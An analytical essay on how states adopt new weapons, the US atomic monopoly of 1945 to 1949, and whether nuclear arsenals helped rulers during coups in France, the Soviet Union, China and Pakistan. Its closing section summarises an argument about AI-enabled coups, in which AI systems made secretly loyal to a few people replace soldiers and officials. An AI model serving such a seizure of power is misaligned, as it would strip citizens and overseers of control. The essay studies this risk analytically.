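Prussia, and later Germany, led in adopting new weapons for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States led for most of the twentieth. Even states that usually adopted weapons early, such as those of Western Europe, lagged by an average of five to ten years.

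States tend to adopt a new weapon sooner when they are in danger. Those that fought a war within ten years of a weapon's first use adopted it about two and a half years sooner, and those with a neighbour that adopted it in that period did so about three years sooner. These estimates allow for how quickly each state usually adopts weapons, but they do not prove that neighbours copied each other, since both may have faced the same enemy. They also leave out states that never adopted the weapon, so they help explain when states adopt it but not whether they do.

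### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. He calls this adoption capacity theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). High costs favour rich states. Difficult organisational changes can favour newcomers, because the leading power may have too many senior officers whose careers depend on the old way of fighting.

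Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and at first used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan, both rising naval powers, had less invested in battleships. They gained the military advantage by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

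Horowitz adds that military technology spreads faster when civilians want it too. Merchants wanted railways as much as generals did, so no state could keep a large lead in them for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian market, and few states can build them. He developed the argument to ask whether AI will spread as commercial technology does or remain with a few powers.

The evidence on adoption lags supports the part about money. Cheap rifles reached almost every army, while jets did not, and states with above-average incomes adopted new arms about four and a half years sooner. The evidence cannot test the part about organisation, because the data record only whether a state had a weapon. A navy that used its carriers badly would look the same in the data as one that used them well. Organisational explanations can also become circular if the only evidence that a force could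 adopt a weapon is that it did. To test them properly, researchers would have to rate armed forces' openness to change before a new weapon appeared.

Ethiopia's later history shows how a state can fall behind again. Menelik could match much of Italy's equipment in 1896 because rifles and field guns were affordable and foreigners would sell them. When Italy invaded again in October 1935, it brought tanks, poison gas and hundreds of aircraft. Ethiopia had only about a dozen aircraft, few of which could fly. Britain and France had restricted arms sales to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the emperor, Haile Selassie, went into exile. Ethiopian fighters kept resisting in the countryside, and in 1941 they and a British-led army drove the Italians out and restored the emperor.

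## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. Several other states, by contrast, had the same kinds of weapons that Italy used against Ethiopia in 1935. The American monopoly is the clearest case of one country having sole control over the most destructive weapon of its time. Yet the United States did not attack its main rival, the Soviet Union, or stop it from building a bomb, and the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years.

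### Bombs, bombers and forecasts

The official bomb totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the higher count comes from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The forecasts by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its predecessor come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

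| Year | American bombs, official total | American bombs, Gartner | Forecast date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | None yet |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 1950 to 1953 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Almost certainly not before 1951, probably not before 1953 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The same, repeated on 24 August |

By either count, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948, and it could not have used them quickly. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the bomb programme, told President Harry Truman that it had no assembled bombs and few people who could assemble one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) describes Truman as visibly shocked.

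Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the atomic bomb. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) counts 22 of them in 1947. These bombers could not reach most Soviet targets from American soil, and from overseas bases some crews would still have had to fly one way. At a test in the Pacific in July 1946, a crew that had practised for months missed its target ship by several hundred metres in perfect weather. By January 1949 the Air Force had more than a hundred modified bombers. But when Curtis LeMay, its new bomber chief, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, not one crew completed the mission as planned.

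Because the stockpile's size was secret, the officers who wrote Broiler, the 1947 war plan, did not know how many bombs existed. According to Battle, they assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities and assumed that at least 100 would be available.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the CIA had repeated its forecast of mid-1953. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, but Steury describes another reason for the mistake, which is that analysts underestimated the Soviet supply of uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little of its own. Around the start of 1947, an informant in an East German factory reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Its output soon reached 30 tons a month, while American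 factories made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts trusted the surveys and decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for such a programme, but the Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

### The offer of international control

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. A government would break the rules just by having such a plant, so inspectors would not have to guess what it meant to do with one.

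The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and set up controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

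The main dispute was over which side would have to trust the other first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Even a sincere American promise to disarm was hard to believe, because American scientists would still know how to make a bomb if the agreement collapsed. But better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreigners inspect it.

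### Proposals for war or an ultimatum

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, privately told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they refused.

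The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most developed argument. From late 1945 he wrote that only a world authority with a monopoly of atomic weapons could prevent nuclear war, and that the United States should press the Soviet Union to join one, threatening war if necessary. He thought the Soviets would probably give way. In a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948, he described the choice as war before the Soviets had the bomb, war after they had it, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted an immediate attack, which he denied. In 1953 he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he acknowledged that he had favoured threatening it, and that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

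Scholars still argue about whether Russell's proposal amounted to advocating preventive war. He hoped to avoid fighting, so it is unfair to group him with people who simply wanted to bomb Moscow. But his proposal would have led to the same war if Stalin had refused.

### Why the United States did not attack

The simplest explanation for Truman's restraint is the shortage of bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports an estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400, a number the United States did not reach until 1951. But Truman's shock in April 1947 at how few bombs there were suggests that he had not known, so the shortage probably does not explain his restraint before then.

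The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. Battle puts Soviet strength in 1948 at 175 divisions, plus 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than 20 American and Western European divisions. Many Soviet divisions were far below full strength, but American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in a war.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, assuming every bomb reached its target. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its leaders to lose control of the population. It expected most Soviet people to become more willing to fight, and thought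 the army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, although it would later run short of fuel. The committee nevertheless strongly favoured using the bomb early if war came.

These findings are a bigger problem for Russell's argument than its arithmetic is. Harmon and colleagues did not expect the attack to produce a Soviet surrender, and their figure of 2.7 million deaths leaves out those in the land war that would have followed. The arithmetic alone can favour an attack. Suppose a later war between two nuclear powers would kill 200 million people. An attack that killed 2.7 million and prevented such a war would save lives on average if the chance of one was above about 1.4 per cent.

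Moral restraint also mattered. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948 he told Lilienthal that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon because it killed women and children. The public wanted its soldiers home, and an American surprise attack would have looked much like Pearl Harbor. Yet Truman's officers kept planning to bomb cities if the Soviets attacked, so the restraint applied mostly to starting a war.

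American leaders may also have thought they had plenty of time. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum from the CIA's director to Truman, predicted that the Soviets would have no more than 20 bombs in 1955 if they built their first in 1953, and no more than 50 if they built it in 1950. If this belief had been the main reason the United States didn't attack, the Soviet test should have made an attack much more tempting. The United States had about 300 bombs in 1950, while the Soviet Union had only a handful. But a government policy review that April rejected preventive war, because bombing alone would probably not make the Soviets give in and many Americans would find a first strike repugnant. Truman's government also publicly rebuked officials who called for preventive war.

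Fear of losing Western Europe and reluctance to start a war therefore explain American restraint better than the shortage of bombs or the mistaken forecasts do, because that fear and reluctance persisted after the stockpile had grown and the forecasts had proved wrong.

### What the monopoly gained

American officials sometimes hinted at the bomb. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, perhaps as a joke, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets did not stop stalling. Their meeting ended without agreement. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin a direct threat in 1946, when Soviet troops were slow to leave Iran. Leitenberg (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons and 50 Years of International Political History*, found that Truman had sent no such message. The troops left after protests at the United Nations and an Iranian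 promise of oil rights.

The monopoly gained the United States very little in Eastern Europe. Communists took full control of Poland and Hungary in 1947 and of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The Soviet army was already in the region or close by, and the United States could not have forced it out without a major war.

The monopoly's effect is harder to judge in Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviets blocked the land and water routes to the western half of the city. The United States and Britain supplied it by air, and Truman sent B-29s to Britain, though Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that they were not nuclear-armed. The Soviets never shot down the transport aircraft, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have made them more careful. But the bomb did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, and he had another reason to end it, because the airlift had shown that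 the blockade was not working.

The monopoly may have helped the United States save money more than it helped it gain territory. In 1948 the armed services asked for a combined $29 billion, and Truman held them to less than $15 billion. American planners counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Without it, Truman would have found it harder to send so many soldiers home.

### The dispute over nuclear threats

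Political scientists have since compared many crises to test whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 "compellent" threats between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change to the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

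Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and other challengers 32 per cent. The success rate was 16 per cent when only the challenger had nuclear weapons. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage for nuclear states. They argue that nuclear weapons can destroy a city but cannot capture one intact, and that using them would do a challenger so much harm that the threat is not believable unless its survival is at stake. In 1982, for example, Argentina ignored Britain's demand to leave the Falkland Islands, although only Britain had nuclear weapons.

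Other researchers have found advantages to having nuclear weapons. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reported in 2009 that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig reported that in crises between two nuclear states, the one with more warheads won more often.

The studies disagree largely because they count different things. Beardsley and Asal drew on a database of international crises, as did Kroenig. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 per cent of those crises involved no coercive threat. The database also counts victories won by fighting as successes, including the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann classify that war as a failure because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the United States had to fight.

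A state can also win a crisis by keeping what it already has. The Western powers wanted to stay in Berlin and did, so a study of crises could reasonably count Berlin as a success. A study of compellent threats would leave it out unless the Western powers had threatened force to reopen the roads. Both sets of results could be right if nuclear weapons help states keep what they have but don't help them take things from others.

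Sechser and Fuhrmann's approach is better for studying blackmail, but it could miss countries that give way before anyone threatens them. They tried to correct for this by modelling which states make threats as well as which threats succeed, and their result did not change. Any such model could still miss concessions that left no public record.

None of this is strong evidence about a worldwide monopoly. Kroenig's cases each involve two nuclear powers. Sechser and Fuhrmann list no American threat between 1945 and 1949. Their data also exclude demands between states already at war, and so omit Japan in August 1945, which surrendered days after the atomic attacks, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it.

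### Who controlled the bomb at home

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members were civilians. The president decided how many bombs to make and could order the commission to hand them to the armed forces. In July 1948 the military asked for custody of the bombs. Truman was worried about a version of the guard problem and refused, saying that he did not want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one. The military began to receive the weapons during the Korean War, and by the end of the 1950s it held more than 90 per cent of them.

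The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack also began as a restraint on the military. After Nagasaki, the army could have dropped the next bomb when it was ready, so Truman ordered that nobody use another without his express permission. No law required him to consult Congress, and few members of Congress knew enough to question him. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 act, complained in 1949 that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. In a speech quoted in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010), he said that the question of disclosure went "to the very heart of our democratic system of government".

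The political scientist Robert Dahl developed this complaint in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that Americans had in effect handed decisions about nuclear war to a small group of guardians, who claimed the right to decide because of their expertise. In his view, technical knowledge does not qualify anyone to judge how many deaths a political aim is worth. He proposed that randomly chosen citizens study such questions at length and advise the government.

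In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American constitution and that governments should abolish them. A leader who wants a conventional war must persuade Congress to declare it and many thousands of soldiers to fight it, and any of them can refuse. Nuclear weapons let a very few people kill millions without that consent.

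Defenders of presidential control reply that voters choose the president, and that Congress pays for the weapons and can change the law. They add that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. That is a serious point about retaliating against a missile attack, but it does not justify letting one person start a nuclear war, and it did not apply in the 1940s, when preparing an attack took days. A better reply to Scarry is that Truman sent a conventional army to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress to declare war. Presidents can evidently go to war without Congress even if they don't use nuclear weapons, although they still need soldiers who will fight.

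Truman still answered to voters while he had sole authority over the world's only atomic weapons. His party lost both houses of Congress in November 1946, and he barely won the 1948 presidential election. Dahl and Scarry were right that a few people controlled one enormous decision, but that control did not give them power over the rest of American politics.

### How far one case goes

The American case shows that a state with a military monopoly does not always use it to dominate its rivals. It is weak evidence of how often a state would, because even if half of all governments in this position would attack, a single case would still have an even chance of showing restraint. The four years count as only one case, since the same president faced the same Soviet army throughout.

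The United States was also an unusual country to hold such a monopoly. It was already the richest country in the world, its voters were tired of war, and its weapon could destroy Soviet cities but not occupy them. A weapon that could disarm a rival without killing millions of people would have removed some of the main reasons for restraint. A different government might also have shown less restraint. Stalin, who had annexed the three Baltic states in 1940 with ordinary troops, might have used a four-year atomic monopoly very differently.

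## Nuclear arsenals during coups and political crises

Coups or mass disorder broke out in France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan while each country had nuclear weapons or was testing them. These cases are better evidence than the American monopoly of whether a nuclear arsenal protects a ruler from enemies at home, because no American general tried to overthrow Truman. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of all four. Control of the weapons did not decide who won in any of these crises, and it usually went to whoever had already won.

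### Algiers, April 1961

In 1961 Algeria was still part of France, and about 480,000 French military personnel were there to fight a rebellion for independence. President Charles de Gaulle had returned to power in 1958 with the help of officers who expected him to keep Algeria. In April 1961 he spoke for the first time of "a sovereign Algerian State". Four generals, Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller, then led a coup to stop him. It began on the night of 21 April with at least six regiments. By the next morning the generals held Algiers and had the support of about 25,000 men.

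France was about to carry out its fourth nuclear test, at Reggan, a base deep in the Algerian Sahara. According to Tertrais's chapter on the episode, the technicians had recently postponed the test to 1 May because the device was not ready. De Gaulle learned of the coup early on 22 April and decided that morning to bring the test forward. Reggan received orders to explode the device on or after 24 April.

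Challe telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the tests and a fellow air force officer. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe asked Thiry not to set off his "little bomb" but to "keep it for us". Thiry reportedly answered, "Yes, yes, we'll see", and hesitated for about a day. On 23 April the commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the coup, and his headquarters told every unit in the region to obey Challe. The base commander at Reggan distrusted his own armoured units so much that he kept them out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise.

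The scientists urged Thiry to go ahead. Some feared that the rebels would use the device to blackmail Paris, and the rising heat threatened to ruin the measurements. The forecast for 24 April was bad, so Thiry chose dawn on the 25th. The scientists sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy as a decoy, while an engineer in a small Citroën drove the core of the device about 50 kilometres across the desert to the firing tower.

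The device exploded at 6.05 a.m. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew. Sand winds had risen before the test, and the chain reaction did not start properly. Pierre Billaud, the engineer in charge of the device, put the yield at 0.7 kilotons, compared with the planned 15.

The strategist Donald Brennan wrote in 1968 that France had exploded the device to keep the rebels from capturing it. Later writers repeated the story, including the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, until French officials persuaded him that it had "never happened". Tertrais thinks both versions are wrong. Former aides recalled that de Gaulle wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. If he had feared capture, he could have told Thiry to destroy the device at once. At the base, however, fear of capture did influence the timing, and the officials who spoke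 to Jenkins may not have known this. Many details come from memoirs and interviews decades later, so the exact sequence is uncertain, but the witnesses agree that politics affected the date.

The generals could hardly have used the device as a weapon. It was built for a test, and the equipment to assemble and fire it was in the tower. Even a demonstration explosion would have required the scientists' help. The coup failed for other reasons, as de Gaulle appealed to the nation on television and radio, and many conscripts who heard him on their transistor radios refused to follow rebel officers. Salan and Jouhaud had opposed the nuclear programme, and in 1958 Jouhaud had asked, "How is the atom bomb going to help us pacify Algeria?"

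### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev came much closer to controlling a usable arsenal. The Soviet president, defence minister and chief of the general staff each had a nuclear briefcase, a portable console for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. On 18 August the plotters cut off communications at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea, and his briefcase lost its connection at 4.32 p.m. The next evening officers flew it to Moscow with its memory erased. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, both supported the coup, so the plotters then had all three briefcases.

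Researchers disagree about what the plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup could have done with the nuclear command consoles. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates evidence that Russian prosecutors collected. The heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and Tsypkin reports that they agreed to stop the plotters from giving orders to the strategic nuclear forces. He also reports that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining consoles. The colonel whose division ran the president's console testified that the whole system could not work without it.

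Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the Soviet chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais, thinks the plotters kept more control than this. He says the other two consoles gained full powers once the president's went offline, and that someone used them on the morning of 19 August to put nuclear forces on higher alert. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet far east, recalled that crews loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time he could remember. The head of the air force openly opposed the coup but could not prevent this. The navigator's story is weak evidence because it comes from a blog post written twenty years later, but a submarine commander separately described an alert in the Northern Fleet. Sokov does not know whether the plotters could have launched missiles when no enemy attack was under way. Both accounts may be partly right, since the commanders could have blocked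 a launch after the alert had gone out.

Official statements from the time do not settle the matter, because the Soviet leaders who made them had an obvious reason to calm foreigners, whatever had happened. The Soviet foreign minister said that the command structure had not changed "in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). Gorbachev told the American senator Sam Nunn that the weapons had never been out of central control, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2021) show that Nunn was not reassured.

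The briefcases made no visible difference to the outcome. The plotters needed soldiers to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was leading the resistance with a large crowd around the building. Key units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

### China and Pakistan

In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against his rivals in which he encouraged young militants, the Red Guards, to attack officials. China had tested its first nuclear weapon two years earlier. That September, workers at its main nuclear weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into hostile factions. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas to a target in the western desert. Some observers thought nobody had authorised the test. But Nie Rongzhen, the head of the nuclear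 programme, later called it a "somewhat risky assignment", which suggests the order had come from above.

In January 1967 Mao's nephew led a radical group that tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had to order their interception. The next month Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the nuclear test site there unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. This is the clearest case of someone using a nuclear site to bargain with his own government. It is hard to tell whether the threat worked. Beijing used the army to restore order in the following months, but it also did so in provinces without nuclear sites, and another general replaced Wang in 1968. In Qinghai, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building from radicals, and in March the army took over the weapons factory. China's nuclear weapons did not protect the government from disorder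 in these months, and ordinary troops had to protect the nuclear programme itself.

Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, ordered the country's nuclear tests in May 1998 and lost office in a coup in 1999. The weapons did not protect him because the army controlled them. General Pervez Musharraf, who led the coup, then headed the new authority in charge of the weapons, but he resigned as president in 2008 to avoid impeachment.

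Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked in the body that manages the country's arsenal, argues in Sokolski and Tertrais that political upheaval never disturbed control of the weapons. He credits a national consensus on the nuclear programme. His former job gives him a reason to defend the system, though his account also includes a dispute over access. After the military ruler Zia ul-Haq died in a plane crash in 1988, the new president kept the programme's secret files from the prime minister. The president handed them to the army when he had to leave office in 1993.

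Tertrais suggests that nuclear weapons strengthened the army over civilians in Pakistan and did the opposite in France. De Gaulle proposed in 1962 that voters elect the president directly, partly because he thought one person needed the legitimacy of a direct vote to control nuclear weapons. The new system lasted and made French presidents stronger. A nuclear arsenal can therefore change who holds power within a country. In France it did so slowly, through a constitutional reform that de Gaulle could make only because he had already defeated the generals.

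### Four countries out of nine

Tertrais counts nine states that built nuclear weapons and finds that four of them had severe political crises that affected control of the weapons. The other five were the United States, Britain, South Africa, India and North Korea. He leaves out Israel, and including it would make the figure four in ten.

Three of the ten upheavals on his list came before the country had a nuclear weapon: Pakistan's coups in 1958 and 1977, and the French crisis of 1958 that returned de Gaulle to power. That leaves Pakistan with only the 1999 coup, which, if Khan is right, did not threaten control of the arsenal. By a stricter standard, then, the figure is three in ten.

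The longer a country keeps nuclear weapons, the more time it has to have a crisis. By 2013, when the book appeared, the ten states had possessed nuclear weapons for a combined total of just over 400 years, so the seven remaining upheavals came at a rate of about one for every 60 years of possession. At that average rate, a country that kept them for 60 years would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one upheaval. The real risks differ greatly between countries, and two of the seven upheavals happened in the Soviet Union within four months of each other. Still, "four in nine" will probably become five or six in time, even if nuclear-armed states do not become less stable.

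Bunn points out in *Beyond Crises*, the last chapter of the same book, that in most of these crises nobody knows in detail how close the government came to losing control, or what the people who wanted the weapons planned to do. Henry Sokolski argues in the preface that each government would probably have fallen if its crisis had gone differently. That is hard to believe of France, where the generals gave up because too few soldiers would follow them. A test device in the Sahara would not have changed that.

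### Nuclear-armed regimes that fell

The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it dissolved. After the failed coup, Gorbachev competed with the leaders of the Soviet republics for authority over officials, taxes and soldiers. In November 1991 his defence minister complained that several republics were refusing to take part in the annual draft. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the country. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev heard the news after the American president did. Lunev (1995) recounts in *Do the Russians Know Where Their Nuclear Weapons Are?* that Gorbachev handed the nuclear briefcase to Yeltsin on 25 December. By then Yeltsin had taken over most of what remained of the central government.

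When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 3,000 of its strategic nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In early 1992 officers at bases in Ukraine began swearing allegiance to the new state, which gave Ukraine physical control of some weapons but not the codes to arm them. A Ukrainian military study had concluded that the country could not afford to maintain an arsenal. The long-range missiles were also of little use against Russia, because Moscow was too close for them to hit. By 1996 all the weapons had gone to Russia.

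For a few months in 1992, control of the arsenal did seem to bring power at home. Marshal Yevgeni Shaposhnikov commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, and he and his chief of staff held two of the three nuclear briefcases. In theory he answered to several presidents, but Sokov argues that in practice he answered to nobody. His headquarters drafted military agreements that the presidents barely had time to read, and in the first quarter of the year the armed forces overspent their budget by at least 60 per cent. But by March, officials who reported only to Yeltsin held all the briefcases, and that spring he created a separate Russian army and defence ministry. Shaposhnikov also commanded a huge conventional army, so his brief independence may have had little to do with nuclear weapons.

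Starting in the late 1970s, South Africa's white minority government secretly built six atomic bombs, mainly to bring Western governments to its aid if Soviet-backed forces invaded. The bombs were of no use against strikes, sanctions and revolts in the Black townships. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990, and technicians had taken them apart by mid-1991. Black South Africans voted in a national election for the first time in 1994, and the African National Congress won. De Klerk said that the outside threat had faded, while critics suspected that he did not want a Black government to inherit the bombs. On either explanation, he did not think they could keep his government in power.

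### Why the weapon is little use at home

When Yeltsin had a heart attack in November 1995, his chief bodyguard, Alexander Korzhakov, took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly declared, "Whoever has the button has the power." Yeltsin dismissed Korzhakov seven months later. President Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card he needed to identify himself when giving a nuclear order, but this did not affect his hold on the presidency during the months before anyone noticed.

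A ruler who used a nuclear weapon against a rebellious capital would destroy what he or she wants to govern. The explosion would kill supporters along with opponents and wreck ministries, factories and the homes of soldiers the ruler depends on. Yeltsin had the world's largest nuclear arsenal when armed supporters of the Russian parliament rose against him in October 1993, but he defeated them with tanks.

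Sokov describes an incident from January 1990, when nationalists in Soviet Azerbaijan were trying to seize nuclear weapons. Bombers were about to fly some of the weapons to safety when a crowd of civilians blocked the runway. One crew fired its aircraft's cannon into the concrete, moving the line of fire towards the crowd until people scattered. Sokov heard this from a participant who asked not to be named, and a second source confirmed the outline. If the account is true, the crew had to use a conventional weapon to clear unarmed civilians even though the aircraft was loaded with nuclear weapons.

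Nuclear weapons might be more useful to a ruler against a distant region that wanted to break away. During a revolt in Algiers in January 1960, one of de Gaulle's ministers suggested, apparently half in jest, using France's first nuclear device on the rebels. But Russia fought separatists in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996 without using nuclear weapons, and lost. A threat to destroy the region would have been hard to believe because Russia claimed the land and its people as its own.

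Using nuclear weapons also requires obedient officers and technicians. The guard problem remains even though few people are needed, the point that troubled Scarry, because each of them is harder to replace. When General Xu refused to march on Beijing in 1989, the government found other soldiers. At Reggan, only one general was in charge of the test and only one team knew how to fire the device, so their refusal would have stopped it, whoever gave the order.

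A nuclear arsenal probably does help a regime against foreign invasion. But foreign intervention has removed far fewer dictators than regime insiders have.

### Why insecure rulers still want it

Rulers who fear their own armies often have a reason to want unconventional weapons. Many promote officers for loyalty rather than skill, divide their forces and limit contact between units, which makes a coup harder but also makes the army worse at fighting foreign enemies. Political scientists compared countries around the world from 1970 to 2001 and found that leaders who had weakened their armies in these ways were more likely to seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to form alliances. Iraq's Saddam Hussein, for example, feared that a larger conventional army would endanger his regime, and he used chemical weapons in his war with Iran in the 1980s.

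Dangerous neighbours could explain part of this pattern, since they give a ruler reason to want such weapons whether or not he fears a coup. The researchers took foreign threats into account, but secret weapons programmes are hard to measure. If their explanation is right and rulers at risk of a coup are more likely to seek the weapon, nuclear-armed states could have more coups than others even if the weapon did nothing to cause them.

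### Code locks and divided authority

Governments that own nuclear weapons have to stop unauthorised people from using them. In 1960 a team from the US Congress visited bases in Europe and found aircraft with foreign pilots and American nuclear weapons ready for use. Bunn recounts that the only sign of American control at one base was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The United States then developed code locks, which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code that someone else holds. Under a two-person rule, nobody can be with a weapon or carry out a launch step alone.

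Some governments also separate the weapons from the forces that would deliver them. The Soviet Union gave its warheads to a special branch of the defence ministry, which released them to other units only on orders from above (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Silo-based missiles later became an exception because they had to be ready at short notice. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. The system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid strike. China still keeps most of its warheads away from its missile brigades, in a central store run by an organisation that answers directly to the Communist Party's military leadership. Mark Stokes, who wrote the book's chapter on China, thinks the Cultural Revolution encouraged this arrangement, although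 fear of a Soviet attack may also have contributed.

Locks and separate storage make theft or a rogue launch harder, but they also make it harder to respond if an enemy attacks first or kills the leaders. The Soviet backup consoles were meant to preserve the ability to respond in those cases. But in August 1991 they gave two supporters of the coup a possible route into the command system as soon as Gorbachev's telephone lines went dead.

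Safeguards also protect a ruler less than they seem to. A code lock can stop an officer from using a weapon without permission, but he can still refuse the ruler's order to use it.

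## The argument from this record to advanced AI

An officer can refuse an order, but a machine doing the same job might always obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar built an argument on this possibility in *AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems supply capabilities or cooperation that people used to supply. The argument has five premises:

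1. Rulers have always needed many people to fight, administer and work for them.
2. Advanced AI could replace those soldiers, officials and workers.
3. Its makers or owners could make it loyal to a few people, openly or secretly.
4. A few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that decide who wins.
5. A regime built this way could last indefinitely.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy, and keep control of it. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Some routes to a coup need only some of these capabilities. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a president whose automated army obeyed him personally would not need better AI advice than anyone else, because the plan would be obvious.

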